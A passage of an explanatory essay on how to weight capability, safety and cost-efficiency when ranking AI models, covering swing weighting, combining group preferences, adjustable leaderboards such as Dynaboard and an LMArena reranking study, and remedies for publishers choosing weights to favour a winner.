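Rescaling these to sum to 100% gives weights of 64%, 26% and 10%. The extra question shows how consistent the person's answers are, but the number of questions grows quickly, from three for three criteria to 36 for nine.

Aalto University's *Web-HIPRE Help* describes a program that offers direct weighting, pairwise comparison and swing weighting, so a group can check whether the choice of weighting method changes its answer.

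### Importance without a range

Asking how important safety is compared with capability isn't enough to determine a weight, because the question doesn't specify amounts of either. Suppose a hospital answers that safety is 2.5 times as important. In the four-system example, both columns span 30 points, so after min-max rescaling a point of safety counts 2.5 times as much as a point of capability. If safety scores on a different shortlist ran only from 84 to 85 and capability scores still spanned 30 points, the same weights would make a point of safety count as much as 75 points of capability, which the hospital never agreed to.

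The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) rules out weights based on importance alone. Its example is a family buying a car. Safety matters a great deal to them, but if every car they are considering is about equally safe, it should have a low weight in this choice. Parnell and Trainor (2009) note that many analysts who don't know the underlying mathematics still ask only about importance.

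The toaster family almost makes this mistake. The father cares most about even toasting, until his daughter points out that every toaster on the shortlist is above average. Raising the weight on evenness and lowering the others in proportion would only have increased the winning toaster's lead, because it already has the top rating for evenness.

### A swing-weighting example

Swing weighting asks people to compare specific improvements. For the four-system example, the hospital could do this as follows:

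1. Imagine a system with the worst score in every column: 60 for capability, 55 for safety and 50 for cost-efficiency.
2. Choose the one score it would most like to raise to the best in the table. The hospital chooses safety, from 55 to 85, and gives this swing 100 points.
3. Rate the other swings against it. The hospital gives 40 points to raising capability from 60 to 90, and 30 to raising cost-efficiency from 50 to 65.
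4. Divide each rating by the size of the swing. This gives 3.33 for safety, 1.33 for capability and 2 for cost-efficiency.
5. Rescale these numbers to sum to 1.

The resulting weights on the original scores are 50% for safety, 20% for capability and 30% for cost-efficiency. C comes first with 74, followed by B with 73, A with 63 and D with 56.5. An evaluator who uses min-max scores would get the same ranking without step 4, because the rescaling already divides by the range.

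Cost-efficiency gets more weight than capability, even though the hospital cares less about its swing, because that swing is half as wide and each point is therefore worth more. Someone who asked the hospital only about importance could easily have ranked the two in the wrong order.

The calculation assumes that every point in a column is equally valuable. A hospital might care far more about raising safety from 55 to 70 than from 70 to 85, and would then need to convert the scores to values first. If a new system widens the range of scores in a column, the hospital should rate the swings again, though people often adjust their ratings too little. *Multi-criteria analysis* suggests a fixed scale for options that arrive one at a time, as AI models do. On this scale, 0 could be the lowest acceptable performance and 100 the highest feasible.

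The manual also describes how a group can agree on ratings. Everyone writes down a number without discussion, the group displays the results, and the people with the highest and lowest numbers explain their reasons. A smaller group, usually the decision maker or senior participants with a broad view of the trade-offs, then settles the rating. The manual calls the question of whose preferences count most "ultimately political".

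### When groups disagree

Suppose a software firm and a regulator also weight the original scores.

| Group | Capability | Safety | Cost-efficiency | Ranking and totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 20% | 50% | 30% | C 74, B 73, A 63, D 56.5 |
| Software firm | 60% | 20% | 20% | A 76, B 73, C 66, D 63 |
| Regulator | 10% | 80% | 10% | C 80.5, B 77.5, A 62, D 56 |
| Average of the three | 30% | 50% | 20% | B 74.5, C 73.5, A 67, D 58.5 |

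Averaging the weights puts B first, although no group ranks it first. Combining the three rankings with the Borda count puts C first, with 7 points to B's 6, A's 5 and D's 0. C also wins by pairwise majority, because the hospital and the regulator both prefer it to every other system.

The methods give different results because averaging reflects how strongly each group prefers one system to another. The hospital's total for B is 1 point lower than its total for C, and the regulator's is 3 points lower, but the firm's is 7 points higher. The Borda count records only that each group ranks one of the two systems one or two places above the other. Averaging makes sense if a point means the same to all three groups, which is hard to establish.

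Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the hospital claimed to give capability no weight, the average weight on capability would fall to 23%, below the 25% at which B and C change places, and C would win. Under the Borda count, the firm could use a different tactic and move C from third to last in its ranking, which would leave B and C tied. That tactic would not work under pairwise majority, but Arrow's theorem shows that no way of combining rankings avoids every defect.

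*Multi-criteria analysis* recommends continuing the analysis with several sets of weights when a group can't reach consensus, because people can sometimes agree on an option without agreeing on the weights. Here, B is never more than 3 points behind a group's favourite, while C trails by up to 10 and A by up to 18.5, so all three groups might accept B. They need to agree only if they must share a system or publish a joint ranking. Otherwise, the hospital can buy C and the firm can buy A.

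The newer UK guidance tells analysts to record disagreements and test whether they affect the result. In its example, raising the weight on one criterion from 50% to 60% turns a lead of 85 to 78.5 into a deficit of 82.5 to 83. (The guidance lists one of the second option's scores as 40 in an earlier table and 80 in this one. With 40, the two options would not have changed places.)

### Tools that let users set the weights

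Researchers at Facebook AI and Stanford built an early adjustable leaderboard. In *Dynaboard*, Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) argued that there is "no single correct way to rank models". Their leaderboard had a default ranking, but users could change the weights on accuracy, speed, memory, fairness and robustness and immediately see the new ranking.

Ma and colleagues put the criteria on a common scale by converting each one into units of performance. They sorted the models by performance, measured how much a criterion changed for each point of performance between neighbouring models, and averaged the results. If memory use changed by an average of half a gigabyte per point of accuracy, each gigabyte saved was worth 2 points. This exchange rate is based on the models that developers have built, so it may differ from the trade-off a user would accept. It can also change when a new model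 is added to the comparison.

By default, performance had half the weight and the other four criteria shared the rest. Ma and colleagues rejected equal weights because they would favour models that are fast and small but nearly useless. Changing the default weights could still alter the rankings considerably. In sentiment classification, FastText, a small and fast model, came last of seven with the default weights. When the weight was split between accuracy, speed and memory, it rose to third and passed T5, even though its accuracy was 53% and T5's was 73%.

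*Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022) proposes the same kind of score for search systems, with weights set by the leaderboard's creator. It also suggests two simpler options: set a limit on cost or response time and rank by accuracy, or set a minimum accuracy and rank by cost or speed.

In 2026, Jung and colleagues tested an interface that let people rerank models using LMArena votes. Because the order of the models varies between types of prompt, the interface lets users select the types they care about, give some of them double weight and read example prompts. Ten people took part in 45-minute sessions, including AI engineers, a security consultant, a university lecturer and a credit data analyst. Each had to choose the most suitable of ten models for a scenario, such as a customer-service or tutoring chatbot, while thinking aloud. Jung and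 colleagues report five main findings:

- **Checking beliefs:** Some results confirmed what participants expected and others contradicted it. One participant who considered Claude Opus the best model found that Gemini Pro did better on the categories they had selected.
- **Narrowing the categories:** Broad categories often contained irrelevant prompts. A participant choosing a model for mathematics teaching kept only topics from high school and early university.
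- **Reading examples:** Participants read individual prompts and answers to understand why a model ranked highly.
- **Judging the evidence:** One participant dismissed a 100% win rate because it came from too few votes. Another gave less weight to comparing decimals, reasoning that students could do that themselves.
- **Using rankings as an aid:** Participants began to treat rankings as support for their own judgement. One planned to show colleagues the priorities first and then the ranking that followed from them.

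The study suggests that people with relevant experience can use such a tool sensibly. It does not show that the tool improves their decisions, because it had no comparison group and did not test whether the chosen models worked better in practice.

Reweighting the prompts also can't change what the votes measure. Two language models checked answers to mathematics problems in the LMArena data. When one answer was right and the other wrong, voters who picked a winner chose the right one only 74% of the time. A user who gives mathematics all the weight still gets a ranking that depends partly on style.

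### Separate rankings and profession indices

Microsoft publishes separate rankings for quality, safety, cost and throughput on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Visual Studio Magazine's *Shortly After Debut, GPT-5.3-Codex Dominates Microsoft Foundry AI Model Leaderboard* (2026) lists GPT-5 Pro as the leader for safety, GPT-5 Nano for cost and GPT-OSS-120B for throughput.

*Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) introduced the safety ranking and a chart that plots safety against quality. Users can look for the safest model at a given level of quality, or for the highest-quality model that meets a safety threshold. The ranking is based on how often harmful prompts from HarmBench succeed. Liu acknowledges that no single open-source benchmark covers every aspect of safety, and that HarmBench covers only a limited set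 of harmful topics.

According to Microsoft, users can also plot quality against cost or throughput. Such charts don't require anyone to choose weights, but each compares only two criteria. A model can be beaten on both criteria in every such chart even though no single rival beats it on all criteria. This happens if one rival has higher quality and is cheaper but less safe, and another has higher quality and is safer but costs more.

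Harman and Scheuerman, in *Multi-Criteria Model Comparison for Large Language Models*, took a different approach to HELM at a 2025 workshop. They look for a model that beats every other on a majority of criteria, and use the Borda count if there isn't one. They applied this method to 67 models in eight categories. Llama 2 was best for accuracy, fairness and robustness but seventh overall, partly because it had no scores for calibration, efficiency or summarisation. It still received 41 points for efficiency, where most models had no score, but only 19 for calibration, where most had one.

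Harman and Scheuerman also explain how competition organisers can give a criterion more influence without assigning it a weight. Under the Borda count with five models, a criterion that ranks all five can separate first from last by four points, but a pass-or-fail criterion can separate them by only one. Organisers who care strongly about unequal treatment of job applicants could therefore measure it on a continuous scale, while those who care less could use a pass-or-fail threshold.

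Artificial Analysis offers another alternative to a single general ranking, with indices for six professional fields. It weights each ability by how often it occurs in the work of that field, using a classification of work activities in the style of O*NET, a US database of occupations.

| Ability | Finance | Strategy and operations | Legal | Healthcare | Engineering | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
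| Knowledge of the field | 30% | 30% | 35% | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Multi-step office work | 30% | 35% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| Reasoning | 20% | – | 15% | 10% | 30% | 35% |
| Using business apps | 10% | 30% | 5% | 10% | – | – |
| Long documents | 5% | 5% | 10% | 15% | – | 5% |
| Avoiding invented answers | 5% | – | 10% | 10% | – | – |
| Using a terminal | – | – | – | – | 15% | – |

These weights are easier to justify than one set for everyone, but frequency is not the same as importance. A doctor may rarely rely on a model for an unfamiliar drug dose, yet one invented dose could do more harm than many badly formatted reports. A 40-point improvement in avoiding invented answers adds 4 points to the healthcare index, as much as a 16-point improvement in office work. A hospital could reasonably set a minimum score for avoiding invented answers, then use the index to compare the models that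 meet it. Like importance, frequency alone doesn't account for how far apart the models' scores are.

### One ranking or many

People who defend a single published ranking value comparability. If everyone uses the same weights, a journalist, an investor and a buyer all mean the same thing when they call a model first. A single list is also simple enough for readers who wouldn't study a nine-column table. It also puts pressure on developers, because a company that finishes seventh in a well-known ranking has to explain why. One participant in the LMArena study defended established leaderboards more narrowly, as still relevant for research, but preferred task-specific evaluation for deployment.

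Supporters of adjustable or multiple rankings reply that a single ranking is of little use to people with different needs. Ma and colleagues give the example of an engineer who needs the smallest and fastest model that reaches 80% accuracy. A ranking by accuracy alone serves this engineer badly, and it presents the publisher's values as if they were facts about the models. Pressure to rank well can also lead developers to work on the wrong things. Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy-only leaderboards encouraged researchers to neglect efficiency and fairness.

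Defenders of a single ranking can answer that adjustable weights still hide many value judgements, because the publisher chooses the tests and scales. Jung and colleagues themselves warn that users may have narrow goals, incomplete understanding or organisational biases. A manager who already prefers one model can move the sliders until that model ranks first. Many users may also never use the sliders. Jung and colleagues mention only two of their ten participants using the double-weight feature, although others adjusted the importance of categories in their heads.

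Buyers have a stronger case for setting their own weights, because they bear the consequences of the choice and usually know what they need the model for. A common ranking is more useful for public scrutiny of developers, since a company could dismiss a private one as a matter of taste. A publisher can serve both purposes by providing default weights that users can change, as Dynaboard did. The defaults still need a good justification, because they determine the ranking most people will quote.

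### Incentives to choose or exploit weights

A publisher who has seen the scores can often choose the winner by choosing the weights. In the four-system example, changing only capability's weight can put A, B or C first, and the publisher could give a plausible reason for any of the three. Even an honest publisher who expects a famous model to win may look for faults in the weights when it loses and stop looking once it wins. Artificial Analysis' September revisions drew this kind of suspicion, although the company had other reasons for the changes.

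An index's weights also give developers a reason to focus on the tests that count most. If the same effort can raise any one test score by 10 points, it adds 1.5 points to the index if the test has 15% of the weight, but only 0.5 if it has 5%. This focus is useful if the developer improves the skill that the test is meant to measure, but harmful if the developer mainly trains the model to handle the test's format or neglects something valuable that has a low weight.

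Multiple rankings make it easier for developers to advertise selectively. In the example, A's developer can truthfully cite capability, B's the equal-weights average, and C's safety. Suppose ten models are equally good and the leader of each ranking is random and independent of the others. A given model has a 10% chance of leading one ranking, but a 47% chance of leading at least one of six. Real rankings are correlated, which lowers the 47% figure, but a claim to be first still means less when the developer could choose from many rankings.

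### Possible remedies

A publisher that fixes the weights before anyone sees the scores cannot adjust those weights to produce a particular winner. The Government Analysis Function notes that in public tenders, the buyer may settle the whole scoring model, including the weights, before considering any bids. The publisher should fix the endpoints of each scale at the same time. Otherwise, the scores could change the ranges and therefore the effect of the weights.

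Fixed weights become outdated as models reach top scores on some tests. A publisher could keep each set of weights for a stated period and announce the next set in advance. This would not prevent all favouritism, because the publisher could still choose tests on which it expects a particular developer to do well.

Publishing the full score table lets readers apply their own weights, as the hospital, firm and regulator did. They can also discard dominated systems and check for double counting. A publisher can release the table while keeping the test questions private. The scores need to be precise enough, though, because letter grades can hide differences that decide the order of two companies, as in the AI Safety Index.

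Ma and colleagues recommend that anyone who quotes a score from their leaderboard also report the model's rank, the other models' scores and the weights. This would make selective advertising easier to spot, but only if developers follow the advice or journalists ask for the missing details.

Switching weights are useful for readers who don't want to recalculate the ranking. In the example, a publisher could state that, with equal weights on the other two criteria, C leads when capability counts for less than 25%, B leads between 25% and 50%, and A leads above 50%. The hospital would see that its preference for C depends on a difference of only 5 percentage points in capability's weight. An index with nine tests could give a similar range for each test, adjusting the other weights in proportion.

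Switching weights, the points at which changing one criterion's weight changes the winner, cover only one change at a time. Several smaller changes together can still alter the winner. If a publisher will release only the score table or the switching weights, the table is more useful, because readers can calculate the switching weights from it but not the reverse.
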